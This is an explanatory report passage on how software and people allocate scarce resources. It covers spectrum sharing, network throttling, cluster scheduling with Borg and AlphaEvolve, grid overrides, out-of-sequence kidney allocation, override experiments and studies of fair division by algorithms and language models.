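The number of companies running the software is also shrinking. The FCC has approved eight systems, of which six were running in March 2026. In June Google announced that it would close its own system a year later (Neenan, 2026, *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*). Google Cloud tells customers in *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement* to move to another provider before 10 June 2027. Federated Wireless, which has about 85% of the market, warned in December that a late rush to switch could interrupt service (Neenan,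 2026, *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*). Federated stands to gain from customers who switch early, but the risk is plausible, because a radio can't transmit in the band without a SAS.

This concentration makes the FCC's strongest sanction, revoking certification, much harder to use against Federated than against a company with 1% of the market. The FCC has the same authority over both, but if it revoked Federated's certification, about 375,000 radios would have to switch providers or stop transmitting.

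### Learned spectrum sharing

The US defence research agency DARPA tested spectrum sharing without a central allocator in its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Teams built radio networks that used AI to share a band. In a large emulator called Colosseum, the networks exchanged messages about their spectrum use and requirements and chose their own frequencies. A University of Florida team, GatorWings, won the final and its $2 million prize.

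The scoring gave competitors a reason to cooperate. Until every network in a match reached a minimum level of performance, each team received the weakest network's score, so a team couldn't win by starving the others. Outside a contest, someone would have to set that minimum, measure each network's performance and enforce the result. Rival companies would also have reason to report their needs selectively.

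DARPA's emulator moved to Northeastern University, where researchers still use it, but CBRS kept its fixed rules. Researchers have since applied machine learning to tasks related to allocation more often than to allocation itself. Sanders and Schumann, for example, trained a classifier to tell CBRS signals from background noise, which could help an inspector find out who was transmitting.

In *Investigation of Intelligent Resource Management for Aviation Communications*, Knoblock, Gasper and colleagues at NASA let a neural network assign channels, but only in simulation. Aircraft close enough to interfere with each other need different channels, just as neighbouring countries on a map need different colours. The network gives each aircraft a probability for each channel, and training penalises the chance that two neighbours get the same one. With only two channels, if one aircraft has a 90%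 probability of getting channel 1 and its neighbour has a 20% probability, the chance that both get the same channel is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%.

When there are too few channels, this network minimises the number of clashes, so it may put two neighbours on the same channel. A SAS, by contrast, refuses a grant when the calculated interference would exceed a limit. For messages that keep aircraft safe, a supervisor would probably want to apply a similar hard limit to the network's proposals.

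### Service tiers, throttling and geofences

Network operators sell service tiers whose settings determine how the equipment treats a customer's traffic. A priority setting determines whose packets go first when a link is full. A throttle caps a customer's speed, often after they have used up a monthly allowance, and can apply even when the link has spare capacity. A geofence sets the area in which a satellite terminal works.

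These settings can matter little for years and then determine who can communicate. Suppose a satellite beam carries 100 megabits per second. On a normal day, priority customers use 40 and standard customers use 60, so everyone gets what they want. During a flood, priority demand rises to 90.

| | Priority customers receive | Standard customers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 40 | 60 |
| Flood, priority traffic always first | 90 | 10 |
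| Flood, capacity shared two to one | 67 | 33 |

Standard customers lose five sixths of their capacity under the first rule and a little under half under the second. Someone chose between the two rules long before the flood, perhaps when designing a price list, and nobody changed a setting during it. That earlier choice determines how much capacity a clinic on the cheaper plan keeps.

A case from California shows how hard an override can be to obtain. In the summer of 2018, Verizon slowed the data connection of a Santa Clara County fire department vehicle that was helping to coordinate the response to a huge wildfire, because the department had exceeded its plan's data allowance. Anthony Bowden, the fire chief, said in a court filing that the speed fell to about one two-hundredth of normal. Staff asked Verizon to lift the limit, but got their speed back only after paying for a more expensive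 plan. Verizon later said that its policy was to remove such limits in emergencies and that its customer support had made a mistake. The company could have lifted the limit within minutes, but the person who took the request either didn't know the policy or didn't apply it.

Geofences raise the question of who should have this power. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to activate its Starlink satellite service near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Elon Musk refused. He later stressed that the company had not switched anything off, but for Ukraine's forces the effect was the same as a shutdown. Because coverage was off by default, a private company could deny them service by leaving the setting unchanged.

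*Decisions without deciders*, an August 2026 opinion essay in The Space Review, argues that such settings allocate national capability under pressure. A satellite operator acting within its contracts may determine which hospital network or military unit stays connected. The essay argues that a learned model makes the problem worse, since logs rarely show which alternatives the model considered, and it proposes audit requirements for satellite bandwidth. It doesn't describe a particular incident in which software chose wrongly, so it is better read as a warning than as evidence of how often this happens.

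Some priorities already come from public rules. For example, the US Telecommunications Service Priority programme requires carriers to restore certain essential circuits first after a failure. A hospital or agency must enrol before an emergency to receive this priority.

### Queues, quotas and pre-emption in a computing cluster

Computing jobs can wait, so a cluster has more ways to ration its capacity. Google's cluster manager, Borg, is a well-documented example. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) explains how it worked at the time.

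To run jobs on Borg, Google's cluster manager, a team first needs a quota, which entitles it to set amounts of processing, memory and other resources at a given priority, usually for months. Borg immediately rejects any job that exceeds its team's quota. Jobs within quota join a queue. The scheduler handles them from high priority to low, rotating among users at the same priority, and usually finishes a pass through the queue in less than half a second.

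If a high-priority job doesn't fit, Borg can pre-empt lower-priority tasks, stopping them and sending them back to the queue. Suppose web searches surge and the search service needs another 1,000 processors. Borg might take them from a research team's overnight analysis. If that analysis saves its progress every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 500 processor-hours. Borg doesn't let production services, the ones that users depend on directly, pre-empt one another. Otherwise one job could displace a second, which would displace a third, and so on.

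Managers make the important choices outside the scheduler, when they decide how much high-priority quota each team gets. Google limited that quota to its actual capacity, so teams could expect production jobs within their quota to run. Everyone had unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but little assurance that those jobs would run, because the machines were usually full. A method such as dominant resource fairness can divide capacity between teams of equal standing, but someone still has to decide which teams have equal standing.

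### Autopilot and AlphaEvolve

Teams used to tell Google's Borg system how much memory and processing power each job might need. Because Borg could kill a job that exceeded its memory limit, they asked for more than the jobs needed. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen et al., 2020) describes the system Google built to set these limits automatically by applying machine learning and hand-tuned rules to a job's past usage.

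Google measured slack, the part of a limit that a job doesn't use. Slack was 46% when people set the limits and 23% when Autopilot set them. A job that uses 10 GB of memory would therefore reserve about 18.5 GB with a limit set by a person and 13 GB with one set by Autopilot. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten. Google didn't assign jobs to the two groups at random, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Still, people have good reason to over-reserve when they want to keep their own jobs from failing, and with Autopilot they no longer have to guess the limit.

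Google put considerable effort into getting engineers to use Autopilot. The company showed them what the system would recommend before they switched it on, moved some kinds of jobs to it automatically, and let teams supply their own methods for setting limits. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the fleet's resource usage.

In 2025 Google DeepMind described an AI system that had written part of the allocation rule itself. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied it to the way Borg chooses a machine for each job. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors can't accept more work, so its memory is stranded. AlphaEvolve looked for a scoring function that would avoid this, and found a short one:

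score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB:

| | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Machine 2 | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

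Borg picks machine 1, where the job takes half of each resource and leaves the rest in balance. On machine 2, the job would leave 2 processors and 56 GB, much of which might go unused. The last two terms of the formula lead to this choice because their sum is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal.

The researchers developed the function on simulations of past workloads and tested it on recent workloads they hadn't used to develop it. Google then introduced it across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

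They chose it over a policy from deep reinforcement learning partly because it performed better, and partly because engineers could easily read, debug and deploy the code and predict its behaviour. Anyone can check the table above with a pocket calculator, whereas a neural policy would show only the two scores. The function ranks only machines that Borg has already judged able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit.

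AlphaEvolve designs the rule, and people decide whether to adopt it. Engineers can spend a week examining one formula, which Borg can then use for millions of placements without further review. That is a far better use of their attention than reviewing placements, provided that the tests represent the work the cluster will do. But the 0.7% measures only how tightly jobs fit together. The function doesn't decide which team's job runs first, which is the most contentious part of the allocation.

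### Who decides on AI chips

Senior managers at AI companies settle the largest disputes over computing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast in October 2025 that the company's leaders divide its AI chips between research and products, and the heads of research then divide the research share. A small team moves chips between projects as some wind down and others start. Brockman described the process as painful because every team has a good case for more chips.

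A promise from management is weaker than a quota that software enforces. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to that share and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. A scheduler could have reserved the capacity and recorded any reduction. The same leaders could still have changed the quota, but the team could have cited the recorded figure when it objected.

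### What a person can still stop

The three resources leave people different chances to intervene.

| | CBRS spectrum | Network bandwidth | Computing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the software | Up to 300 seconds to clear a channel | Milliseconds or less per packet | Often under a second to place a task |
| What people can undo | They can return the channel, but not the lost connection time | They can lift a throttle, but not recover a failed call | They can restart a job, but it loses unsaved work |
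| What people can stop | One radio, one SAS or the whole band | A throttle or geofence, if they reach someone with the authority | A running job, or the use of a new rule |
| Who changes the rule | The FCC, after public consultation | The operator | The cluster's owner |

Allocation mistakes do the least harm in computing, because a job that loses its slot can usually run later. A phone call or a factory machine controller can't wait, so restoring its connection an hour later doesn't make up for losing it.

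Stopping everything is often easier than correcting one allocation. Under the CBRS rules, the US president can order all CBRS radios off the air, and the SAS operators must pass on the order as soon as technically possible. But no procedure lets a supervisor keep a hospital's radio on and shut off a car park's instead within the 300 seconds allowed. Rule-setters could prepare for this by letting network operators mark a few radios as essential, up to a limit so that they don't mark them all.

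The speed of the software is a poor guide to how soon people can correct a bad rule. Google's engineers could presumably restore Borg's previous scoring function within days if the new one caused trouble. The software that clears a CBRS channel has five minutes to do so, but the FCC's consultation on the rules the software applies was still open after 20 months.

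## What records of human overrides show

Electricity grid operators, transplant networks and some retailers have released more about their overrides than the FAA has about refusals of SMART's recommendations. They allocate different resources, but their logs and experiments give some idea of whether outcomes improve when people override software.

### Power plants that operators dispatch by hand

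A grid operator has to match electricity supply to demand from minute to minute. Power plants offer to run at certain prices, and an optimiser searches for the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading a power line.

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW). A distant plant offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it carries only 70 MW, so the optimiser takes the other 30 MW from a city plant at $50. The total cost is $2,900 an hour. An operator then sees that the voltage in one district will fall too low unless an old plant there runs at its minimum of 20 MW, at $90. The optimiser's model doesn't include the voltage limit, so the operator orders the old plant on by hand. The $50 plant drops to 10 MW, and the total cost rises to $3,700 an hour.

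The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, calls such an order an exceptional dispatch. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), these orders accounted for 0.41% of the electricity used on its system in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024.

| Energy from exceptional dispatch | Share in 2025 | Main source or reason |
|---|---|---|
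| Plants started or kept running at minimum output | 59% | Largely voltage support |
| Extra output that the market would probably have bought anyway | 28% | One wind project supplied over 60% of it late in the year |
| Extra output that cost more than the market price | 13% | Mostly tests of new plants |

Only some of these orders reflect disagreement with the optimiser's recommendations. For example, a new plant on test hasn't submitted any bids, so the software makes no recommendation for it. The orders added about $8.4 million in costs, slightly less than in 2024.

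Operators also intervene before the optimiser runs, by changing the demand forecast. In the early evening, when solar output falls and demand peaks, they added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast for the 15-minute market, so that the software would have more plants ready. They added only about 430 MW in the 5-minute market. The difference helps make 15-minute prices higher than 5-minute prices, a cost that the $8.4 million doesn't include. A count of exceptional dispatches leaves out these forecast changes, which may affect the market more than the dispatches do.

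Operators can also block an instruction before it reaches a plant, for instance when a sensor has sent false data or when the software has modelled a pumped-storage plant poorly. In 2025, 63% of the start, stop and reconfiguration instructions they blocked in CAISO's area were orders to shut a plant down. That imbalance makes sense if a plant takes hours to restart, because shutting it down by mistake may leave the grid short of power, which is worse than wasting some fuel by keeping it on.

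CAISO reports what exceptional dispatches cost but not what would have happened without them, so its log lacks the avoided loss needed for the override formula. If one order in 2025 prevented a blackout, the $8.4 million was well spent. The reasons recorded for the dispatches are still informative. An operator who orders plants on for voltage support month after month is making up for a limit missing from the model, and engineers may be able to add it.

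Overrides can also change how the parties bid. The owner of the old plant in the example could ask for $900 instead of $90 if the operator has no alternative. CAISO limits what it pays in many such cases. Neighbouring grids in its real-time market pay only the market price for manual orders, which removes the incentive to bid high in the hope of an override.

### Organ offers that skip the list

When someone in the United States donates a kidney after death, an algorithm ranks the waiting patients who could receive it. It ranks them mainly by waiting time, with adjustments for factors such as distance, immune sensitivity and whether the patient is a child. An organ procurement organisation then offers the kidney to patients' transplant centres in that order, and each centre accepts or declines on the patient's behalf.

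A procurement organisation can override the ranking by offering the kidney directly to a centre it expects to accept. That centre may give the kidney to any of its patients, and the skipped centres may never learn that it was available. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that about 1 in 45 transplanted organs went out of sequence in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. For kidneys alone, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports 328 out-of-sequence transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors that year.

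Organisations also began skipping patients much earlier in the list, typically at about the 466th patient in 2020 and about the 29th in 2024.

The defence of skipping is that following the list wastes organs. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that about 1 in 5 donated organs go unused, usually because nobody finds a recipient in time. A kidney deteriorates while centre after centre declines it, and some surgeons are much more willing than others to use one from an older or sicker donor. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that skipping, properly used, saves transplantable organs and shortens waiting times. Procurement organisations are also under more pressure, because regulators now judge them partly by how many of their organs reach a patient, and a 2021 change to the kidney rules widened the area in which they have to make offers.

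### Whether skipping saves organs

Yu and colleagues tested this defence on 4,313 pairs of kidneys. In each pair, one donor's first kidney went to a patient in sequence and the second went out of sequence. The two kidneys usually have similar quality, so low donor quality can't easily explain why only one was allocated out of sequence.

| Median or share | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
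| Recipient's place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Hours without blood supply, on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Nautical miles travelled | 122 | 164 |
| Recipient's years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23% | 29% |

In 2024, only about 15% of the second kidneys went to the centre that had just accepted the first, although that centre was an obvious choice if the aim was to place the second kidney quickly. The rest travelled further on average. Recipients and their new kidneys survived about equally well in both groups, but the study didn't follow the patients whom the organisations had skipped.

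These results strongly suggest that donor quality doesn't explain all the skipping, but they are weaker evidence that the skipping was unnecessary. A centre that accepts one doubtful kidney may not want to risk a second. One kidney may also have an injury or awkward anatomy that the national data don't record. The out-of-sequence kidney came from the donor's right side in 58% of pairs, and surgeons often find right kidneys harder to transplant because the vein is shorter.

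The study also included only kidneys that somebody received, so it can't show how many would have gone to waste without skipping. Suppose an organisation places ten kidneys out of sequence. If centres would have refused three of them until it was too late, skipping adds three transplants and moves seven from patients higher on the list to patients lower down. If all ten would have been transplanted anyway, skipping adds none and moves all ten. The records look the same in both cases. The patient organisation DPC (2025) asked the government in May 2025 to find out whether skipping reduces waste and to publish the answer.

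Later trends don't settle whether skipping rescued many kidneys. If it did, more should have been discarded as skipping declined. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* puts the share of transplants out of sequence at 19% for 2024 and 15.2% for June 2025, and the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026) reports that the share of kidneys discarded also fell in 2025. But donations fell too, and if organisations recovered fewer of the doubtful kidneys, the discard rate would have fallen whatever happened to skipping.

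Even the count of overrides is uncertain. Procurement organisations enter a code when they bypass a patient, but some use the code for "other" and give the reason in a free-text note. Yu and colleagues found about 7% of the bypass entries only by searching these notes for words like "aggressive" and "open offer". *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* concludes that this practice leads people to underestimate how often organisations depart from the list.

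### The official response in 2025 and 2026

Federal rules let a centre transplant an organ outside the usual order if it would otherwise go to waste. It is much less clear how certain the waste has to be and who decides. In February 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that oversees transplants, ordered the national transplant network to tighten its policies and definitions. The order also required a plan to make members comply with the waste exception, according to the network's response (OPTN, 2025).

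Procurement organisations might have preferred an approved fast route for kidneys at risk. The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reproduces a notice to members from that August, which stated that the network had approved no such exemptions. The government launched a public dashboard of skipping rates that month, and HRSA designed reports comparing each organisation's rate with others'.

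Changing the allocation rules has taken longer than measuring departures from them. A working group formed in 2025 had a team for faster kidney placement, but in January OPTN (2026) described the group's proposals as still conceptual. For lungs, a 2026 proposal would change the ranking to reduce travel and complexity. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* predicts that this will improve compliance but not end skipping. Patient groups led by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) had already objected to changes in lung allocation, arguing that the problem had largely resolved itself.

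### Why overridden and accepted decisions aren't comparable

People tend to override unusual cases, which would turn out differently from ordinary ones even without an override. Suppose a flow manager handles 1,000 flights. On 900 ordinary ones, the software's slots cause an average delay of 10 minutes. The other 100 are caught in storms and would wait 40 minutes with the software's slots, but the manager finds them better ones and they wait 30. Overriding saves 10 minutes on each of these flights, but it appears to triple the delay because the log shows an average of 30 minutes for overridden flights and 10 for accepted ones.

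The bias can also make a supervisor's overrides look better than they were. If a procurement organisation skipped the list mainly for excellent kidneys, those transplants would have excellent results, even if the kidneys would have done just as well when offered in list order.

Analysts can limit the comparison to overridden and accepted flights in similar weather, but this removes only the recorded differences. Overrides often happen for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a phone call from a pilot. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* similarly notes that kidneys are allocated out of sequence for so many reasons that the "out-of-sequence" label doesn't identify one kind of kidney.

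An override can also prevent anyone from learning whether the advice was good. If a judge detains a defendant despite advice to release them, the court can't find out whether they would have returned for trial.

### Experiments that restrict overrides

A company can avoid much of this bias by randomly choosing where overrides take effect. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven planning tool's recommendations. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

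Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) suggests that merchants know more than the software when a product has little sales history. For example, a merchant may know that the first warranties on a three-year-old car model are about to expire, so independent garages will soon need parts. The merchant has little to add about a part with ten years of steady sales. The retailer could therefore allow overrides for new products and restrict them for old ones.

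*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two newer experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets each product's discount in each country, and category managers can override it with a deeper discount. The researchers randomly blocked some of these overrides before they took effect. In the first experiment, the managers didn't know about the blocking, so they couldn't change their behaviour in response.

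That experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days and included only the half of overrides that the company's forecasts rated worst. Blocking them raised profit by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because some of these products lost money at the discounted prices. The second experiment covered the company's whole range of about 650,000 products for 13 days. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, blocking every override reduced revenue by 38% and had no statistically significant effect on profit.

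The average again combined good overrides with bad ones. Blocking the half of the overrides that the forecasts rated better reduced profit. Managers can spot a trend before it appears in the sales data, but they set the same discount in every country, even where customers would have paid more. Zalando could identify many poor overrides in advance by comparing expected profit margins at the manager's price and the price it replaced. A two-week trial may undervalue the managers' discounts, because clearing stock early can prevent larger losses at the end of a season.

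Other studies attribute the difference to people rather than products. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, which lets researchers compare judges who handle similar cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) recommends deliberate random assignment for studies of college advisers, to separate the adviser's effect from the software's.

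Experiments on shared resources also need to account for how one decision affects others. If Zalando blocks the discount on one pair of boots, some customers buy another pair, so Huelden and colleagues randomised groups of similar products. Similarly, giving one flight an earlier slot delays another, and an experiment that randomised single flights would count the gain but record the delay in the comparison group's results. Randomising whole sectors or whole days would reduce this problem.

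Nobody should block a grid operator's order at random if doing so could cause a blackout. Engineers can instead rerun the optimiser without the order and calculate whether the voltage would have stayed within its limits. For kidneys, a regulator could let organisations leave the list after 50 refusals in some randomly chosen weeks and after 150 in others, then compare how many kidneys went to waste. That would provide the number missing from the paired study while still letting organisations leave the list for any kidney that had been refused enough times.

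### Private knowledge, favouritism and habit

In these cases, overrides do best when the person knows something specific that the software lacks, such as a voltage limit or the likely demand for a new part. A merchant's advantage can disappear as sales data on the part accumulate, and a merchant who keeps overriding out of habit then starts to lose money.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a person should use a limited number of overrides. If the person has one override left and two cases to come, it makes sense to use it on the first case only if the gain exceeds the expected gain from the second. If half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer 10 on average, that threshold is 5. When a few cases offer enormous gains, people should save their overrides for those.

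The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when places became free, which is sensible, since filling a place then deprives other households of less. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Habit could explain these peaks, but so could staffing and intake schedules. The researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past assignments, so caseworkers may not have seen some of these departures as overrides.

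Caseworkers may also depart from a rule because they have a different goal. If the rule gives housing to the most vulnerable household and a caseworker gives it to the one most likely to stay housed, the caseworker's predictions may be accurate. But the caseworker has replaced the rule's objective, and the household that loses its place has no way to contest the change. Zalando's managers may also have pursued a different objective, though with less at stake, because their discounts looked better on revenue than on profit.

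Favouritism is harder to establish from a log. *Becker's Hospital Review*, citing *The New York Times*, attributes part of the rise in skipping to favouritism and convenience. The higher share of privately insured recipients is consistent with that, but it could also arise if centres choose patients who are healthy and can reach the hospital within hours. A procurement organisation may send a kidney to a centre because that centre accepts kidneys from older donors. But if it keeps choosing that centre over others with the same record and distance, the acceptance record doesn't explain the choice. If the record does explain it, the network can build that information into the rule, for example by filtering out offers that a centre's history shows it would refuse.

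## How people respond to allocations they dispute

People can't dispute an allocation they don't know about, and a patient whom a procurement organisation skips may never learn that a kidney was available. People who do find out may object to the facts the allocator used, its rule, or how someone got the right to set that rule. In the three-flight example, B's airline could raise any of these objections after C gets the 10:05 slot.

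| What B's airline disputes | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The system recorded B's planned entry as 10:03 instead of 10:01, so C went first | Correct the time and run the allocation again |
| The rule | The system minimised cost, and B's airline thinks the schedule should decide | Change the objective |
| The authority | C's airline helped choose the rule and B's airline had no say | Let a body that both airlines accept choose the rule |

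A remedy for one kind of dispute rarely settles another. If B's airline objects to the rule of minimising cost and staff respond by rechecking its data, they will find no error and reject the complaint. A dispute over who should set the rule can continue even if both airlines would have chosen the same one. The supervisor on duty can usually correct only factual errors, because someone else is responsible for changing the rule or who sets it.

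### Why allocations are hard to appeal

In a full queue, a flight that moves up after a correction delays every flight it passes, just as an exempt flight does. If staff correct B's entry time before 10:05, for example, C's delay rises from 3 minutes to 8, although C's airline did nothing wrong. Every airline that loses time could reasonably ask to be heard, and the hearings would have to finish before the first slot passes. By contrast, a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it a week later without taking money from another borrower.

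After 10:05, nobody can give the slot back. Staff can pay B's airline, give it priority over another airline on another day, or change the rule for future flights. Similarly, a patient cannot receive a kidney that surgeons have already transplanted into someone else.

An allocator can make appeals easier by holding back some capacity. If a sector can accept 20 flights an hour and one slot is kept free for corrections, staff can fix one error an hour without moving another flight. When nobody appeals in time to use the slot, 5% of the sector's capacity for that hour goes unused.

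Appeals can also favour whoever has the staff to make them. Suppose a large airline and a small one each lose 100 slots to errors, and the large airline appeals 80 while the small one appeals 20. If every appeal succeeds, the large airline recovers four times as many slots, some of them taken from the small airline. A high success rate for appeals therefore doesn't show that they made the allocation fairer.

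### Dividing chores by algorithm or by discussion

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied people who used Spliddit, a website that applies fair-division algorithms to everyday problems. In their first study, 55 people divided rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the fairness of their own share at 5.0 on average and the fairness of the group's result at 4.95. About 30% rated their own share 4 or lower, which includes people who were undecided.

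Many of the complaints were about the allocation rule. The algorithms take account of how much each person values each item, but about two thirds of participants considered an even split essential to fairness. Others had trouble expressing their preferences as numbers. On the website, they had to enter, for example, how many times they would cook to avoid dusting once, and two people with similar feelings might answer 2 and 10. Participants who wanted to give something up for the group had no way to indicate this in the software.

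In the second study, 103 people divided real kitchen chores. Sixteen groups used Spliddit and 17 talked for up to ten minutes. People who talked rated their own share at 6.0, compared with 4.8 for those who used Spliddit, and the gap was wider when they rated the group's result. Several said their share was fair because they had volunteered for it.

Discussion didn't benefit everyone equally, though. One participant described taking the lead early and then getting first pick of the chores. People who usually lead groups rated the group's result much higher after a discussion than after Spliddit, while less influential people saw little difference. Some of discussion's advantage may therefore come from the satisfaction of those who dominated it. Contrary to Lee and Baykal's prediction, participants who knew more about programming tended to give lower ratings to the share the algorithm assigned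 them, though the evidence for this was marginal.

The two methods probably produced different divisions of the chores, so the ratings reflect both the process and the result. The groups were also small, with at most five people in a room. A European flow manager can't assemble 200 airlines every time fog reduces capacity, but the airlines could discuss the rule once a year.

### Explanations and the power to adjust

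Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether people would accept Spliddit's results more readily if they could understand and change them. Seventy-one people in 23 groups divided food they could take home. They rated the result when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after a chance to change it.

The explanation described the algorithm step by step and then showed a table of everyone's preferences, in points, and the items they received. The description alone didn't make people trust the result. The table reassured those who had worried that someone else was stuck with unwanted food. But it made others less satisfied, especially those who had assumed everyone got a first choice and then saw that somebody's items were worth a third as many points as their own.

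Participants saw the result as fairer when they could change it, although only five of the 23 groups (22%) did. Many participants tried alternatives on the screen and found that each one made somebody worse off, which gave them a better reason to accept the result than politeness or fatigue.

However, the condition in which participants could adjust the allocation always came last and included a group discussion, so the experiment can't separate the effects of control, conversation and time. A replication would have to vary them independently, as *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) does with explanations, human oversight and contestability (the ability to challenge a decision).

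The table of points also discouraged some changes. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and the recipient agreed. A third person pointed out that the giver's total would fall, and the group kept the original allocation. Twelve participants blamed any unfairness on whoever had entered the points, a conclusion that would help an organisation avoid blame for its rule.

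Both experiments predate current AI and used low stakes, so they are mainly useful for generating hypotheses. More recent data also cast doubt on the idea that disclosure raises acceptance. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), 150 people judged whether their shares of an imaginary pirate treasure were fair. Those who knew only their own valuations judged 58% of their shares fair, compared with 47% among those who also knew how much the other pirates valued the shares.

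The wording of the question mattered even more. People accepted 73% of shares when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31% when accepting meant declining a swap with another pirate. An airspace authority that asks airlines whether their slots are acceptable could report high satisfaction even if most of the airlines would rather have another airline's slot.

### Voting on a rule designed by AI

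If people dispute who had the right to set a rule, an organisation can let them vote on it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to design a rule that people would vote for. Players in an online game received real money and decided how much of it to put into a shared fund, which the rule then divided among them. The AI's rule compensated players who started with less and penalised those who contributed little. It was more popular than several standard rules and rules designed by human players.

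A made-up example shows how a rule can do both. One player starts with 10 coins and contributes 5, and three players start with 4 coins each and contribute everything. The 17 contributed coins grow to 27.2.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| By share of starting coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

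The second rule rewards effort relative to means, and a player who contributes nothing receives nothing under either rule. Three of the four players gain from the second rule, so it would probably win a vote. But the richer player contributes 5 coins and gets back only 3.9, and losing a vote is no reason for that player to consider the outcome fair. The same could happen if drone operators voted on priority rules. One vote per company would favour the many small operators, while one vote per flight would favour the largest, so somebody would have to decide how to count the votes beforehand.

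### Language models as dividers

People can also ask a language model to propose or judge a division. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models problems that researchers had given to people in 2007. One problem was to divide three items and 5 units of money among three people who valued the items differently.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
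| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, the values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45, but person 3 would still rather have item 1. Giving it to person 3 removes that envy, because person 3 then has 50, but it leaves person 2 with 40. Both solutions add up to 135, so they can't be ranked by total value.

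People chose the equal solution in 55% of their answers and the envy-free one in 13%. GPT-4o proposed the equal solution 8% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never. But when the models chose from a list of solutions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem tested. The models' explanations showed that they often handed items out one by one to whoever valued them most, and sometimes compared values incorrectly. GPT-4o may therefore have favoured equality without being able to construct an equal division.

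These models are now well out of date. Han and colleagues asked people and models the same treasure questions, and one of the models was the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra. Its answers matched those of the corresponding person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. Neither could have reached 100%, because people disagree with each other. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, the majority's answer matches only 60% of them.

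The models differed from people mainly in being stricter. When four people divide indivisible items, it may be impossible to give each of them at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation. Theorists therefore also use weaker standards, such as requiring that a person would stop envying another's share if one item were removed from it. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, but the most advanced models almost never did. If an AI agent negotiating for an airline were this strict, it could reject slots that the airline's own staff would have accepted.

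The models were better than people at finding trades that benefited both sides. When such a trade was available, every model chose one over 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. This ability would be useful for exchanging departure slots. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

### Disagreement that a single answer hides

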